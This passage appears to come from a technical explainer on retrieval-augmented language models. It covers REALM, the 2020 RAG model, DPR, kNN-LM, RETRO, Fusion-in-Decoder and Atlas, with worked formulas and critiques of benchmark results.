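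Most of the gain comes from the retriever. Keeping only the pre-trained retriever lowers the score by less than a point, while keeping only the pre-trained encoder lowers it by almost three. Which words are hidden matters nearly as much as the pre-training itself, since hiding random words leaves REALM just one point above ORQA, which skipped this stage. Rebuilding the index only about every 15,000 steps gives the worst result in the table, below ORQA, so pre-training with such a stale index did harm.

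The ICML version has one more row, for REALM trained on sentences from news articles, with Wikipedia as the datastore. Before fine-tuning, the answer was in the top five retrieved documents 52.0% of the time, compared with 38.5% when the training sentences came from Wikipedia. The final scores were almost the same, at 38.5% and 38.2%, so better retrieval before fine-tuning did not reliably lead to better answers.

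Guu and colleagues also show how a single passage can help REALM predict a missing word. In their example, the word "Fermat" is missing from a sentence saying that an equilateral triangle can be drawn with a straightedge and compass "because 3 is a __ prime". BERT, without retrieval, gave "Fermat" a probability of 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁴, partly because it splits the word into three pieces and has to get each one right. REALM retrieved a passage stating that 257 is a Fermat prime and that a polygon with 257 sides can therefore be constructed with a compass. With that passage, the probability was 1.0. Averaged over all eight candidate passages, weighted by the retriever's probabilities, it was 0.129, so the retriever gave this passage a probability of at most 0.129.

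The encoder might have reasoned by something like analogy, from the 257-sided polygon in the passage to the triangle in the sentence. Or it might just have copied the missing word, which appears right before "prime" in the passage. We can't tell which from this example.

Another test replaced the datastore after training, as Lewis and colleagues did in their test on world leaders. Asked to complete "Jennifer __ formed the production company Excellent Cadaver", REALM chose "Lawrence" with a 2020 copy of Wikipedia, which has an article on the company, and could not recover the name with a 2018 copy. But when asked for the prime minister of the United Kingdom, it answered "Thatcher" with both copies. Guu and colleagues suspect that, despite retrieval during pre-training, the encoder had stored her name in its weights because it appears so often in Wikipedia.

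### Short questions, one passage at a time

Guu and colleagues describe their aim as pre-training a model to perform "reasoning over a large corpus of knowledge", but their tests do not measure this. All three benchmarks consist of short fact questions, such as what the "zip" in "zip code" stands for or which metal has the highest melting point, and on Natural Questions they kept only questions with answers of at most five word pieces. They report no multi-hop results, although HotpotQA, a multi-hop benchmark, had been available since 2018. In the blog post, they name knowledge-intensive reasoning as future work, and *Can Retriever-Augmented Language Models Reason?* (2022) later examined REALM along with other systems.

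The formula gives a reason to doubt that REALM would do well on questions that combine two facts. Each term in the sum has only one passage in it, so the encoder never reads two passages together. To find the birthday of Radiohead's singer, it would need one passage that says both who the singer is and when he was born, or to have one of those facts in its weights already.

The choice of benchmarks also somewhat favored dense retrieval. Guu and colleagues had a sensible reason for using only datasets whose question writers did not know the answers, since such questions are closer to what people really ask. But Lee and colleagues had also tested ORQA on datasets whose question writers did know the answers, and BM25 with the same reader did better on these, with 47.1% against 45.0% on TriviaQA and 33.2% against 20.2% on SQuAD. The 2020 results don't show whether REALM's extra training would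 have closed that gap.

*Knowledge Graph Based Synthetic Corpus Generation for Knowledge-Enhanced Language Model Pre-training* (2020) tested how well REALM fills in blanks without fine-tuning, using a set of probes called LAMA. On facts about people's birthplaces and dates, REALM got 67.4% right and the larger version of BERT got 10.5%. On common-sense statements such as "Time is __", BERT got 19.2% and REALM got 4.8%. Many of the common-sense items are vague enough to puzzle a person, so the low scores mean less than they seem to. Still, the pattern fits a system trained on names and dates.

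### What later work found

Two groups reran REALM on Natural Questions and scored slightly below the published 40.4%. The researchers who ran the LAMA probes got 38.8%, and Balachandran, Vaswani and colleagues (2021), in *Simple and Efficient ways to Improve REALM*, got 39.4%. They suspect the difference comes from when each run stopped training.

Balachandran and colleagues then showed that the published system could score much higher. Guu and colleagues had fine-tuned it on one graphics processor, one question at a time, with approximate search and five passages for the encoder. Exact search, batches of 16 questions and ten passages raised the score from 39.4% to 42.8% without changing the model's design. Reading 100 passages at test time, together with the labels described below, raised it to 44.8%. The 2020 RAG model, which is about three times the size by their count, scored 44.5%. Many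 comparisons from 2020, including some unfavorable to REALM, therefore reflected how much computing each group had used for fine-tuning as well as the quality of its design.

The same study found that reading was a bigger obstacle than searching. In its rerun of the original system, about 63% of the development questions had the answer in the passages the encoder read, but REALM answered only about 36% of the development questions correctly.

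Balachandran and colleagues tested whether REALM does better when it is told which documents are right. REALM's fine-tuning, like ORQA's, counts any passage that contains the answer as a good one, which goes wrong in the way the Alabama question suggests. When asked where the idea of the unicorn came from, the original REALM retrieved a passage about startup companies. Balachandran and colleagues added tens of thousands of human labels marking the right passages for Natural Questions. On top of the larger training setup, this raised the score from 42.8% to 43.2%.

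Labels help a retriever far more if it has never trained on questions. In *End-to-End Training of Neural Retrievers for Open-Domain Question Answering*, Sachan, Patwary and colleagues (2021) measured how often the answer appeared in the top 20 passages on Natural Questions after each stage of training. The rate was 9.4% for plain BERT, 50.6% after the inverse cloze task, and 59.8% after REALM-style training on hidden names and dates. Karpukhin and colleagues measured 59.1% for BM25 on the same Wikipedia passages, so REALM's method can bring a retriever to about the level of a good word-matching formula without labels. Training plain BERT on labeled pairs raised the rate to 79.0%.

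Sachan and colleagues got the best result, 82.1%, by training first on hidden names and dates and then on labeled pairs. Replacing the first stage with the inverse cloze task, which takes less compute, gave 81.8%. REALM's stage was clearly better only when labels were scarce, and its advantage disappeared once they used more than about 40% of the labeled questions. This makes it useful for subjects with few labeled questions.

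More recent systems also train the retriever through word prediction, but change the parts that take the most computation. *Revela* (Cai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses no index during training. It puts 16 chunks of text in a batch and has a language model predict the next word of each chunk while also attending to the other 15, in proportion to the similarity the retriever calculates. If attending to a chunk makes the next word easier to predict, training raises that chunk's similarity. The resulting retriever, trained without labeled pairs, scored 2.8 points higher on a code search benchmark than a retriever with 7 billion weights that was trained on such pairs.

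*Co-LMLM* (Feldman, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) addresses the problem behind the "Thatcher" answer. Like REALM, it trains a language model and a retriever together, but it leaves the words that state facts out of the prediction score, so training does not push the model to memorize them. The model instead learns to emit a marker that triggers a lookup, and then to continue from what the lookup returns. This removes REALM's training signal, because the score no longer measures whether a passage helped to predict the hidden fact. Co-LMLM trains the retriever on labels instead. Small models, trained on examples from Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, mark each fact in the training text and write a question that it answers, and the retriever learns to match questions to facts.

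## How does the 2020 RAG model combine several documents in one answer?

REALM could only answer with a string of words copied from one passage. Later in 2020, Lewis and colleagues built a system that writes its own answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. For each retrieved passage, the generator reads the question with that passage alone and predicts the next token. The system then averages these predictions, giving more weight to the passages that the retriever scored higher. *Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2020), Facebook AI's post announcing the model, calls this late fusion. The generator never reads two passages together, whereas most systems called RAG today put all the passages into one prompt.

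### A retriever that learned from labels

Lewis and colleagues did not train a retriever from scratch. They took the one from the Tolkien example, which Karpukhin and colleagues had named DPR, for Dense Passage Retriever. DPR learned from questions paired with passages that answer them, about 59,000 pairs in the case of Natural Questions. For a question *q*, a right passage *p*⁺ and *n* wrong passages *p*⁻, training reduces the loss

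$$L=-\log\frac{e^{\text{sim}(q,p^{+})}}{e^{\text{sim}(q,p^{+})}+\sum_{j=1}^{n}e^{\text{sim}(q,p^{-}_{j})}}$$

where sim is the inner product of the two vectors. In the earlier example with invented vectors, the Sauron passage scored 7 and the other two scored 5 and 1. The fraction is then 0.88 and the loss 0.13. If the passage on filming in New Zealand had also scored 7, the fraction would be 0.50 and the loss 0.69, so training would push the two scores apart.

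The choice of wrong passages used in training strongly affected retrieval. Karpukhin and colleagues measured how often the top 20 passages contained the answer on the Natural Questions development set. Comparing each question with seven passages that belonged to other training questions gave 63.1%. Taking the seven from the same training batch raised this to 69.1%, because every passage in the batch then serves as a wrong example for every other question without extra computation. A batch of 128 questions raised it to 73.0%. Adding one passage per question that BM25 ranked highly but that lacked the answer raised it to 78.0%, since such passages are harder to tell from the right one.

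TriviaQA has no marked passages, so Karpukhin and colleagues used the highest BM25 result that contained the answer. Some of DPR's labels therefore came from BM25, the method it was meant to replace. The BM25 baseline in the original paper was also somewhat weak. *A Replication Study of Dense Passage Retriever* (2021) closely reproduced DPR's own results but got better BM25 results than the original paper on every dataset. It also found that combining the two methods worked better than the original paper had suggested.

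The generator is BART, a Facebook model with 406 million parameters that was pretrained to restore corrupted text. Each of its inputs joins the question to one passage. Lewis and colleagues train BART and DPR's question network together on pairs of questions and answers, using five or ten passages per question and no labels for which passages are relevant. As in REALM, training raises a passage's retrieval probability if that passage makes the right answer more probable than the other passages do.

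The network that produces passage vectors and the index both stay fixed during training. Karpukhin and colleagues needed 8.8 hours on eight graphics processors to produce vectors for 21 million passages, and another 8.5 hours to build the index, so repeating these steps during training would take a lot of computing time. Training can therefore move a question's vector toward the vector of a useful passage, but it cannot change the passage's vector.

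### One passage for the answer, or one for each token

Lewis and colleagues tried two ways of averaging. Write *x* for the question, *y*₁ to *y*<sub>N</sub> for the tokens of the answer, *p*(*z*|*x*) for the retriever's probability for passage *z*, and *k* for the number of passages. RAG-Sequence averages over whole answers:

$$p(y\mid x)\approx\sum_{z\in\text{top-}k}p(z\mid x)\prod_{i=1}^{N}p(y_i\mid x,z,y_{1:i-1})$$

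RAG-Token averages anew at each token:

$$p(y\mid x)\approx\prod_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{z\in\text{top-}k}p(z\mid x)\,p(y_i\mid x,z,y_{1:i-1})$$

RAG-Sequence and RAG-Token differ only in the order of the sum and the product. Suppose that the retriever gives two passages a weight of 0.5 each, and that the answer has two tokens. The generator assigns the tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 given passage A, and 0.1 and 0.9 given passage B. RAG-Sequence multiplies the token probabilities for each passage and then adds the weighted results, which gives 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. RAG-Token first adds the weighted probabilities for each token, which gives 0.5 for both, and then multiplies them, which gives 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

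Each passage supports half of this answer, and whether the halves should be combined depends on the question. Suppose the passages disagree about a birthday, with 4 May in passage A and 12 July in passage B. Suppose also that the generator gives probability 0.9 to the day and to the month in the passage it reads, and 0.1 to those in the other passage. The answer just calculated is then "4 July", with the day from A and the month from B.

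| Answer | Support | RAG-Sequence | RAG-Token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 May | Passage A | 0.41 | 0.25 |
| 12 July | Passage B | 0.41 | 0.25 |
| 4 July | Neither | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| 12 May | Neither | 0.09 | 0.25 |

RAG-Token gives the same probability to the two real dates and the two mixtures. After "4" is generated, RAG-Sequence in effect puts nine times as much weight on passage A as on passage B, because that token is nine times as probable given A. RAG-Token uses the retriever's equal weights again for each token.

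Mixing is useful when an answer should contain two separate facts. Lewis and colleagues tested this by having the system write clues in the style of the American quiz show *Jeopardy!*, where contestants must name the thing a clue describes. Given the name "Hemingway", RAG-Token wrote a clue that described *The Sun Also Rises* as a novel by the author of *A Farewell to Arms*. The two novels were mentioned in different passages among the five it used. Lewis and colleagues calculated each passage's contribution to each token and found that the passage mentioning a novel contributed most when the model began writing that novel's title.

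The influence of the passages then evened out after the first token of each title. The titles seem to have been stored in BART's weights already, which Lewis and colleagues checked by giving BART the beginning of the clue without any passages. From "The Sun", BART completed the title but then named the same novel twice. When they gave it the clue up to the "A" of the other title, it finished "A Farewell to Arms". The passages had therefore led the model to mention a second book, and its weights supplied most of the title.

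The model can combine facts in a limited way, because the generator takes the tokens it has already written as input, and those may come from another passage. But this helps little with the question about the birthday of Radiohead's singer, because the answer is only a date and doesn't include the singer's name. The system also searches only once, using the original question.

The two versions need different methods of decoding, or searching for the best answer. A model cannot score every possible string of words, so the usual method, beam search, extends a handful of the most probable partial answers one token at a time. This works for RAG-Token because its averaged probabilities behave like those of any language model. A single beam search does not suit RAG-Sequence, because its weights depend on everything written so far. Lewis and colleagues therefore run a separate search for each passage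 and pool the candidates. If the search for some passage did not produce a candidate, they run the generator again to find the candidate's probability given that passage, then add up the weighted probabilities. For longer outputs, they skip the extra runs and count the missing probabilities as zero. In the birthday example, this would lower the score of "4 May" only slightly, from 0.41 to 0.405.

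### Compared with REALM

| | REALM | 2020 RAG model |
|---|---|---|
| Training before any questions | Filling in hidden names and dates, with retrieval | DPR and BART trained separately |
| Labels for the right passages | None | In DPR's own training, none afterwards |
| Passage vectors | Recalculated throughout pre-training | Frozen |
| Answer | A string copied from one passage | New text, one token at a time |
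| Total weights | 330 million | 626 million |

Lewis and colleagues avoided REALM's compute-intensive pre-training largely by starting with a retriever, DPR, already trained on labelled passages for Natural Questions and TriviaQA, two of the benchmarks on which they then tested the system. As they say, their joint training had no direct supervision on which document to retrieve, but DPR's earlier training did. So a higher score than REALM's does not show that the 2020 RAG model has a better way to learn retrieval.

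It is also unclear how much joint training matters once labels are available. Karpukhin and colleagues scored 39.8% on Natural Questions when they trained their retriever and reader together, following Lee and colleagues' approach, and 41.5% when they trained them separately. Lewis and colleagues did gain from joint training, but they started with an already good retriever.

### The results of 2020

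RAG-Sequence answered 44.5% of the Natural Questions test set correctly and RAG-Token 44.1%, compared with 41.5% for DPR with its own reader and 40.4% for REALM. REALM later reached 44.8% with more computing and some labels. The 2020 RAG model also set records on the two smaller sets of search queries. On TriviaQA it scored 56.8%, slightly behind DPR's 57.9%.

Lewis and colleagues point out that a closed-book T5 of similar size to RAG, with 770 million weights, got 28.9% on Natural Questions. The comparison is fair for trained weights, but it leaves out RAG's index, which holds about 15 billion numbers, more than the largest T5 has weights. The index took up about 100 gigabytes of memory, or 36 after compression.

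A system that copies its answers from retrieved passages would have scored zero on the questions behind the 11.8% figure, because no retrieved passage contained the answer. Some of the 2020 RAG model's correct answers to these questions may come from its training questions. Lewis, Stenetorp and Riedel (2020), in *Question and Answer Test-Train Overlap in Open-Domain Question Answering Datasets*, checked 1,000 test questions from Natural Questions by hand and found that 32.5% had a paraphrase with the same answer in the training set. In one such pair, both questions asked who played Pink in the film of *The Wall*. They then split the scores by whether the question or only its answer had appeared in training.

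| System | All questions | Question repeated | Only answer repeated | Neither repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 RAG model | 44.5 | 70.7 | 34.9 | 24.8 |
| DPR with its reader | 41.3 | 69.4 | 34.6 | 19.3 |
| T5, 11 billion weights, closed-book | 36.6 | 77.2 | 22.2 | 9.4 |
| BART, closed-book | 26.5 | 67.6 | 10.2 | 0.8 |

The 2020 RAG model's overall score therefore overstates how well it handles new questions, of which it got about a quarter right. But these results also make retrieval look more valuable. Closed-book T5 beat the RAG model on repeated questions, but its score was well under half the RAG model's on questions where neither the question nor the answer had appeared before. BART, the RAG model's generator without the passages, answered almost none of those questions correctly.

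Human judges compared 452 pairs of *Jeopardy!* clues, each with one clue from RAG-Token and one from BART alone. They could look things up online and did not know which system had written which clue. They found RAG-Token's clue more factual in 42.7% of pairs and BART's in 7.1%. Both were good in 11.7% and both poor in 17.7%, and the judges reached no majority in the rest. They found RAG-Token's clue more specific in 37.4% of pairs and BART's in 16.8%. Given "Washington", BART falsely wrote that the state has the most counties in the country.

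This is decent evidence that passages made the text more accurate, but the judges compared pairs of clues, so it does not show what share of RAG-Token's clues were correct. Both RAG versions also varied their wording more than BART. In the clues, 53.8% of RAG-Sequence's three-token runs were distinct, compared with 46.8% for RAG-Token, 32.4% for BART and 90.0% for clues that people wrote.

### Replacing the retriever

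Lewis and colleagues tested how much the retriever contributes by freezing DPR's question network as well, and by replacing DPR with BM25. The table gives development-set scores for RAG-Sequence. On FEVER, a fact-checking benchmark, the output is a single token, so the two formulas are the same.

| Retriever | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | WebQuestions | FEVER, three labels | FEVER, two labels |
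|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 31.8 | 44.1 | 36.6 | 75.1 | 91.6 |
| DPR, frozen | 41.2 | 52.1 | 41.8 | 72.9 | 89.4 |
| DPR, fine-tuned | 44.0 | 55.8 | 44.9 | 74.5 | 90.6 |

In question answering, most of the gain over BM25 came before joint training began. On Natural Questions, DPR's labeled training added 9.4 points to RAG-Sequence's score, and fine-tuning the question network added another 2.8. Fine-tuning helped RAG-Token more, raising its score from 37.8 to 43.5.

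FEVER is the only task where BM25 scored higher than fine-tuned DPR, by 0.6 points with three labels and 1.0 with two. Lewis and colleagues suggest this is because FEVER's claims focus on named people, places and works, which suits word matching. Another likely reason is that DPR had been trained on questions, while FEVER consists of statements. Frozen DPR scored more than two points below BM25, and fine-tuning on the claims closed most of that gap.

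Joint training could also make the retriever "collapse" on some tasks, such as writing stories, so that it returned the same documents for every input. The generator then learned to ignore the documents, and the system performed no better than BART. Lewis and colleagues suspect that these tasks have less need of facts, or that long outputs give the retriever a weaker training signal. REALM needed a warm start to avoid a similar failure, but RAG's retriever was already good before joint training and still collapsed on tasks that did not clearly reward retrieval.

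### How much reasoning does FEVER test?

FEVER is the closest thing to a reasoning test in the 2020 paper. Given a claim, the system has to find evidence in Wikipedia and then decide whether it supports the claim, refutes it, or does not contain enough information. Lewis and colleagues describe the second step as challenging reasoning over the evidence. Their model got 72.5% of the three-label test set right, 4.3 points behind the best specialized system. With two labels it got 89.5%, compared with 92.2% for a classifier from Thorne and Vlachos (2020), in *Elastic weight consolidation for better bias inoculation*, which received the correct evidence sentence instead of having to find it.

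These scores look less impressive beside BART's, which reached 64.0% and 81.1% from the claim alone. Guessing would give 33.3% and 50%, so BART achieved nearly four-fifths of the 2020 RAG model's lead over guessing without any evidence. Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019) had already found in *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models* that BERT got 61.7% from the claims alone. The cause is how FEVER was made. Annotators wrote claims from Wikipedia sentences and then altered them, for example by negating them, as Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues (2018) describe in *FEVER*. In the training data, 83% of the claims containing "did not" are false according to Wikipedia, as are 88% of those containing "failed to".

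Schuster and colleagues removed this cue by writing a second pair with the opposite facts for each claim and its evidence, such as Tim Roth being an American actor, so that every claim is right with one piece of evidence and wrong with the other. A leading FEVER system's accuracy fell from 81.8% to 58.7% on this test, where guessing gives 50%. Part of the drop may be due to invented evidence that contradicts what the models had learned about the real world, but the drop is large enough that FEVER scores don't look like good evidence of reasoning. Lewis and colleagues do not report a score on this test.

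Even a reader who relied on the evidence would rarely need to combine facts. Thorne and colleagues found that 16.8% of the claims in their fact-checking dataset need more than one sentence of evidence, and 12.2% need sentences from more than one page. For example, checking the claim that the Rodney King riots took place in the most populous county in the USA requires one page that places the riots in Los Angeles County and another that gives the county's population rank. The 2020 RAG model reads each page separately and averages the verdicts, so it would need to have one of these facts in its weights. *What Do Claim Verification Datasets Actually Test?* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) found the same pattern in nine other fact-checking datasets, where most examples only require finding the matching statement.

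*Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) reports errors of another kind. It tested a model with 9 billion weights on 293 claims from FEVER and two related datasets, using small collections in which the evidence was easy to find. In 34 cases the system wrongly reported too little information, although it had all the evidence in 33 of them. Sometimes the model declined to decide, and sometimes a program that checks its verdicts overruled it. For one claim about Labor Day, the model correctly concluded in its written reasoning that the evidence refuted the claim, but then entered "supported" as its verdict. These are failures to use evidence, but most have little to do with long chains of inference.

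### Does replacing the datastore update the answers?

In the test with 82 world leaders, the 2020 RAG model's answers depended on which copy of Wikipedia it searched. It got about 70% right with the copy from the right year and at most 12% with the copy from the other year. But every question had the form "Who is the President of Peru?", and a country's leader is among the easiest facts to look up.

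*SituatedQA* (2021) repeated the idea with a wider range of questions whose answers had changed since 2018, using DPR with its own reader. Replacing the 2018 Wikipedia with a 2021 copy raised the score on these questions only from 7.2% to 11.5%. Fine-tuning on newer data raised it to 17.2%, still well short of the 28.1% the same system got on questions whose answers had not changed. *Atlas* (2022) got better results with a much larger model of 11 billion weights. Its accuracy on 2020 facts rose to 53.1% with a 2020 index, close to its accuracy on 2017 facts with a 2017 index. Its questions were again fill-in-the-blank sentences made from templates, which probably explains part of the difference.

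Facts in the weights can also compete with the passage, as REALM's "Thatcher" answer suggested. *Retrieved but Not Read* (2026) tested this on three recent models using football transfers. Each prompt contained a false statement that a player was still at an old club, followed by a question about the player's current club. Adding the player's up-to-date Wikipedia page reduced outdated answers but did not eliminate them. When a model failed, the page had still raised the new club's internal score, but had lowered the old club's score much less than in successful cases. This test is harder than a plain question because the false statement in the prompt also conflicted with the page.

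The low scores with the wrong Wikipedia copy also matter in practice, because a system that follows its datastore will follow an outdated one. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (2026) proposes measuring how often a genuine but outdated document makes a model miss questions that it answers correctly closed-book.

### How "RAG" came to mean passages in a prompt

Lewis and colleagues used "RAG" for a way of fine-tuning in which the generator and part of the retriever learn together from the final answers. The announcement already left room for a looser reading, because Facebook AI first wrote that the system joins the retrieved documents to the question as context, and only later explained that it makes a separate prediction for each document. The name also fits any system that retrieves text and then generates text.

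The looser method became practical once language models could follow examples in their prompts. *Internet-augmented language models through few-shot prompting for open-domain question answering* (2022) describes giving Google search results to Gopher, a model with 280 billion weights, without changing the weights. This improved its answers, including on events after its training data ended, though it did much worse on those than on questions in general. Prompting probably became more common because fine-tuning a model of that size is expensive, and people who use a model through a company's website usually cannot do it at all.

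By 2025 the surveys had adopted the new meaning. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Evaluation in the Era of Large Language Models* (2025) defines RAG as adding outside knowledge to models with fixed parameters. *A Systematic Review of Key Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG) Systems* (2025) lists the typical steps as cutting documents into chunks, turning the chunks into vectors, ranking them and generating an answer, but does not list joint training. *Review of Inference-Time Scaling Strategies* (2025) still traces the name to Lewis and colleagues and reproduces both of their formulas, but it classes RAG as a way to improve a model's input while the model is in use.

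Unlike the 2020 RAG model, the usual modern system doesn't use the final answer to teach the retriever which passages helped. But its generator reads all the passages in one prompt, so it can connect the page on the riots with the page on the county, which the averaging in the 2020 model prevented.

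## Where can retrieved text enter a model, and does the choice matter?

Retrieved text can enter a model in several ways besides the prompt. Between 2019 and 2022, researchers mixed retrieved words into a model's output probabilities, fed retrieved text to its inner layers, and trained generators to draw on a hundred passages at once. Putting passages in the prompt became the standard method mostly because it was convenient, but it gave up some advantages of the other methods. Since 2025, several groups have gone back to training models together with an external memory, and one of them reports better reasoning scores.

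### Mixing stored words into the output

*Generalization through Memorization* (Khandelwal, Levy and colleagues, 2019) introduced the *k*-nearest-neighbors language model (kNN-LM). Without changing the model's weights, it adjusts each prediction by checking what came next at similar points in a stored text.

To build the datastore, they run a trained model over the text once. At every token they save a vector of 1,024 numbers from the model's last layer, which represents the preceding text, and the token that came next. To predict a new token, the system computes the same kind of vector for the current text *x* and finds the *k* stored vectors nearest to it. Each of these neighbors then votes for its own next token, and closer neighbors get more weight:

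$$p_{\text{kNN}}(y\mid x)=\frac{\sum_{i:\,v_i=y}e^{-d(k_i,f(x))}}{\sum_{i}e^{-d(k_i,f(x))}}$$

Here *f*(*x*) is the vector for the current text, *k*ᵢ and *v*ᵢ are the vector and the next token of neighbor *i*, and *d* is the squared distance between two vectors. The final prediction is a weighted mix of the votes and the model's own probabilities:

$$p(y\mid x)=\lambda\,p_{\text{kNN}}(y\mid x)+(1-\lambda)\,p_{\text{LM}}(y\mid x)$$

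Suppose, with invented numbers, that the text so far is "Dickens is the author of" and the system uses three neighbors. "Bleak" followed two of them, "Dickens wrote" at distance 1 and "Dickens published" at distance 2. "Vanity" followed the third, "Thackeray wrote" at distance 3. The votes are 0.368, 0.135 and 0.050, so "Bleak" gets 0.91 of the total and "Vanity" 0.09. If the model alone gave "Bleak" a probability of 0.10, and λ is 0.25, the mixture gives 0.25 × 0.91 + 0.75 × 0.10 = 0.30. A word that followed none of the neighbors ends up with three-quarters of the probability the model gave it.

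Khandelwal and colleagues measured perplexity, the standard score for next-word prediction, where lower is better. A model with a perplexity of 16 is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing evenly among 16 words. On WikiText-103, a set of Wikipedia articles, retrieving 1,024 neighbors per prediction lowered the perplexity of a model with 247 million weights from 18.65 to 16.12. The datastore contained only the 103 million tokens that the model had already trained on, so the model had not learned everything in its training text. In another test, they trained a model on 100 million tokens of Wikipedia and gave it a datastore of 3 billion. Its perplexity was 13.73, compared with 15.17 for the same model trained on all 3 billion.

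Later work was less encouraging. *Why do Nearest Neighbor Language Models Work?* (2023) recovered 55% of the gain without retrieval, by combining two of the model's own internal vectors. *KNN-LM Does Not Improve Open-ended Text Generation* (2023) found that the method lowers perplexity but can make longer writing worse, and *Great Memory, Shallow Reasoning* (2024) found little benefit on reasoning tasks. The method also stores a vector for every token, and at full precision the vectors for Wikipedia's 4 billion tokens take up about 15 terabytes.

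### Feeding text to the inner layers

That storage estimate comes from *Improving language models by retrieving from trillions of tokens* (Borgeaud, Mensch and colleagues, 2021), the DeepMind paper on RETRO. RETRO retrieves chunks of 64 tokens instead of single tokens, which cuts the Wikipedia index to 215 gigabytes.

RETRO divides its input into chunks of the same length. When a chunk is complete, a frozen copy of BERT turns it into a vector, and a search finds the stored chunks with the nearest vectors. Each stored chunk comes with the 64 tokens that followed it in its original document, so the model also gets an example of how similar text continued. A small encoder converts this text into vectors. As the model generates its next chunk, roughly every third layer draws on those vectors through an operation called cross-attention:

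$$\text{CA}(h,Y)=\text{softmax}(YKQ^{\top}h)\,YV$$

The vector *h* represents the current token, each row of *Y* represents one retrieved token, and *K*, *Q* and *V* are learned matrices. The softmax turns the matches between *h* and the retrieved tokens into weights. The layer uses these weights to average information from the retrieved tokens, then adds the result to *h*. RETRO retrieves nothing for the first chunk of a text because it has no earlier chunk to search with. During training, it also excludes chunks from the document it is predicting, for the same reason that REALM excluded the source passage.

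Because BERT stayed frozen, Borgeaud and colleagues could find every chunk's neighbors before training. Rebuilding the index during training, as REALM did, would have been impractical for RETRO's datastore, which held 600 billion tokens during training and 1.75 trillion during testing.

The largest RETRO model had 7.5 billion weights. On most test sets from the Pile, a large collection of varied text, it predicted text better than Jurassic-1, with 178 billion weights, and Gopher, with 280 billion. Borgeaud and colleagues estimated that retrieval helped about as much as making the model ten times larger. But RETRO did no better than their ordinary model on the Pile's mathematics problems, and they suspect that the neighbors it retrieved for them were unhelpful. RETRO answered 45.5% of the questions in Natural Questions correctly, compared with 30.4% for the ordinary model answering closed-book.

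Some of the improvement in text prediction came from copying. On WikiText-103, RETRO's perplexity was 18.97 with Wikipedia as the datastore and an implausibly low 3.92 with the full 1.75 trillion tokens. Borgeaud and colleagues attribute part of this to overlaps with the test articles that their filter missed. *On the Generalization Ability of Retrieval-Enhanced Transformers* (Norlund, Doostmohammadi and colleagues, 2023) concluded that the gains come largely from tokens that the datastore and the test text share.

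DeepMind did not release RETRO's code, so Wang, Ping and colleagues rebuilt the model for *Shall We Pretrain Autoregressive Language Models with Retrieval?* (2023), with up to 9.5 billion weights and a datastore of 330 billion tokens. For comparison, they trained models of matching design without retrieval on the same text. At 1.5 billion weights, retrieval lowered perplexity from 10.18 to 8.10, and it reduced repetitive output by 21% on average across sizes. It clearly helped on tests that depend on knowledge and made little difference on the rest.

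Wang and colleagues also tried a variant, RETRO++, that puts the most relevant passage directly into the main model's input and sends the others through the encoder. The score on Natural Questions rose from 40.9% to 54.1%. This result supports Borgeaud and colleagues' earlier suspicion that RETRO relied too little on what came through its encoder, and it is also some evidence for putting retrieved text in the prompt.

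### Training a reader on many passages

Izacard and Grave (2020) proposed Fusion-in-Decoder in *Leveraging Passage Retrieval with Generative Models for Open Domain Question Answering*, around the same time as the 2020 RAG model. Both models join the question to each passage and encode each pair separately. RAG then averages the separate predictions, while Fusion-in-Decoder joins the encoded passages end to end and gives them all to the decoder, the part that writes the answer. The decoder can therefore take the name of Radiohead's singer from one passage and his birthday from another.

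Encoding passages separately keeps the computation manageable, because attention compares every token in its input with every other. One hundred passages of 250 tokens contain 25,000 tokens, which make 625 million pairs if encoded together and 6.25 million (100 × 62,500) if encoded separately.

With 770 million weights and 100 passages, Fusion-in-Decoder got 51.4% on Natural Questions, seven points more than the 2020 RAG model. Part of the difference may come from using T5 instead of BART, but the number of passages clearly mattered. Going from 10 to 100 passages added 3.5 points on Natural Questions and 6 on TriviaQA, while most earlier reader models, which copied their answers out of a passage, had stopped improving at 10 to 20.

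Izacard and Grave did not train the retriever. *Atlas*, which has the same kind of reader, trains the two together. The language model calculates how probable the right answer *a* is given the question *q* and each retrieved passage *d*ₖ, and the retriever learns to match the proportions:

$$p_k=\frac{p_{\text{LM}}(a\mid d_k,q)}{\sum_j p_{\text{LM}}(a\mid d_j,q)}$$

If the right answer has a probability of 0.6 with one passage, 0.3 with another and 0.1 with a third, training moves the retriever's probabilities for those passages toward 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Unlike in REALM, the target does not depend on the retriever's current ranking, so training still strongly raises the probability of a helpful passage with a low rank, as long as it is among those retrieved.

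The largest version of Atlas had 11 billion weights and a datastore of nearly 400 million passages from Wikipedia and the web. After training on only 64 questions from Natural Questions, it got 42.4% of the test questions right. Google's PaLM, with 540 billion weights and no retrieval, got 39.6% with 64 examples in its prompt. With the full training set, Atlas reached 60.4%, or 64.0% when it used a copy of Wikipedia from about the time Google's users typed the questions.

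On MMLU, retrieval raised the score of the 11-billion-weight model from 43.5% to 56.4% after training on a few examples from each subject. To see why, the researchers read the retrieved passages for 50 questions that Atlas got right. In 26% of cases a passage contained everything needed for the answer, in 44% the passages gave useful background, in 28% they contained nothing obviously helpful, and in 2% a passage contained the question itself with its answer. Removing passages that might have leaked test questions lowered the score only to 55.8%. But retrieval did not make up for size on MMLU as it had on fact questions. Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion weights and no retrieval, scored 67.5% with five examples in its prompt.

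### Putting text in the prompt of an unchanged model

Ram, Levine and colleagues (2023), in *In-Context Retrieval-Augmented Language Models*, found that the simplest method worked well. Their system searches with the last 32 tokens of the text so far, puts the best-matching passage in front of the text, and has an unmodified model predict the next four tokens. Then it searches again and replaces the passage.

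With BM25 as the retriever, this improved next-word prediction about as much as making the model two to three times larger. The gain was bigger for one model with 6.7 billion weights, which matched the 66-billion-weight model in the same family, but smaller for the largest LLaMA model tested, whose perplexity on WikiText-103 fell only from 6.3 to 6.1. BM25 also beat three dense retrievers, including the averaged BERT vectors that RETRO uses.

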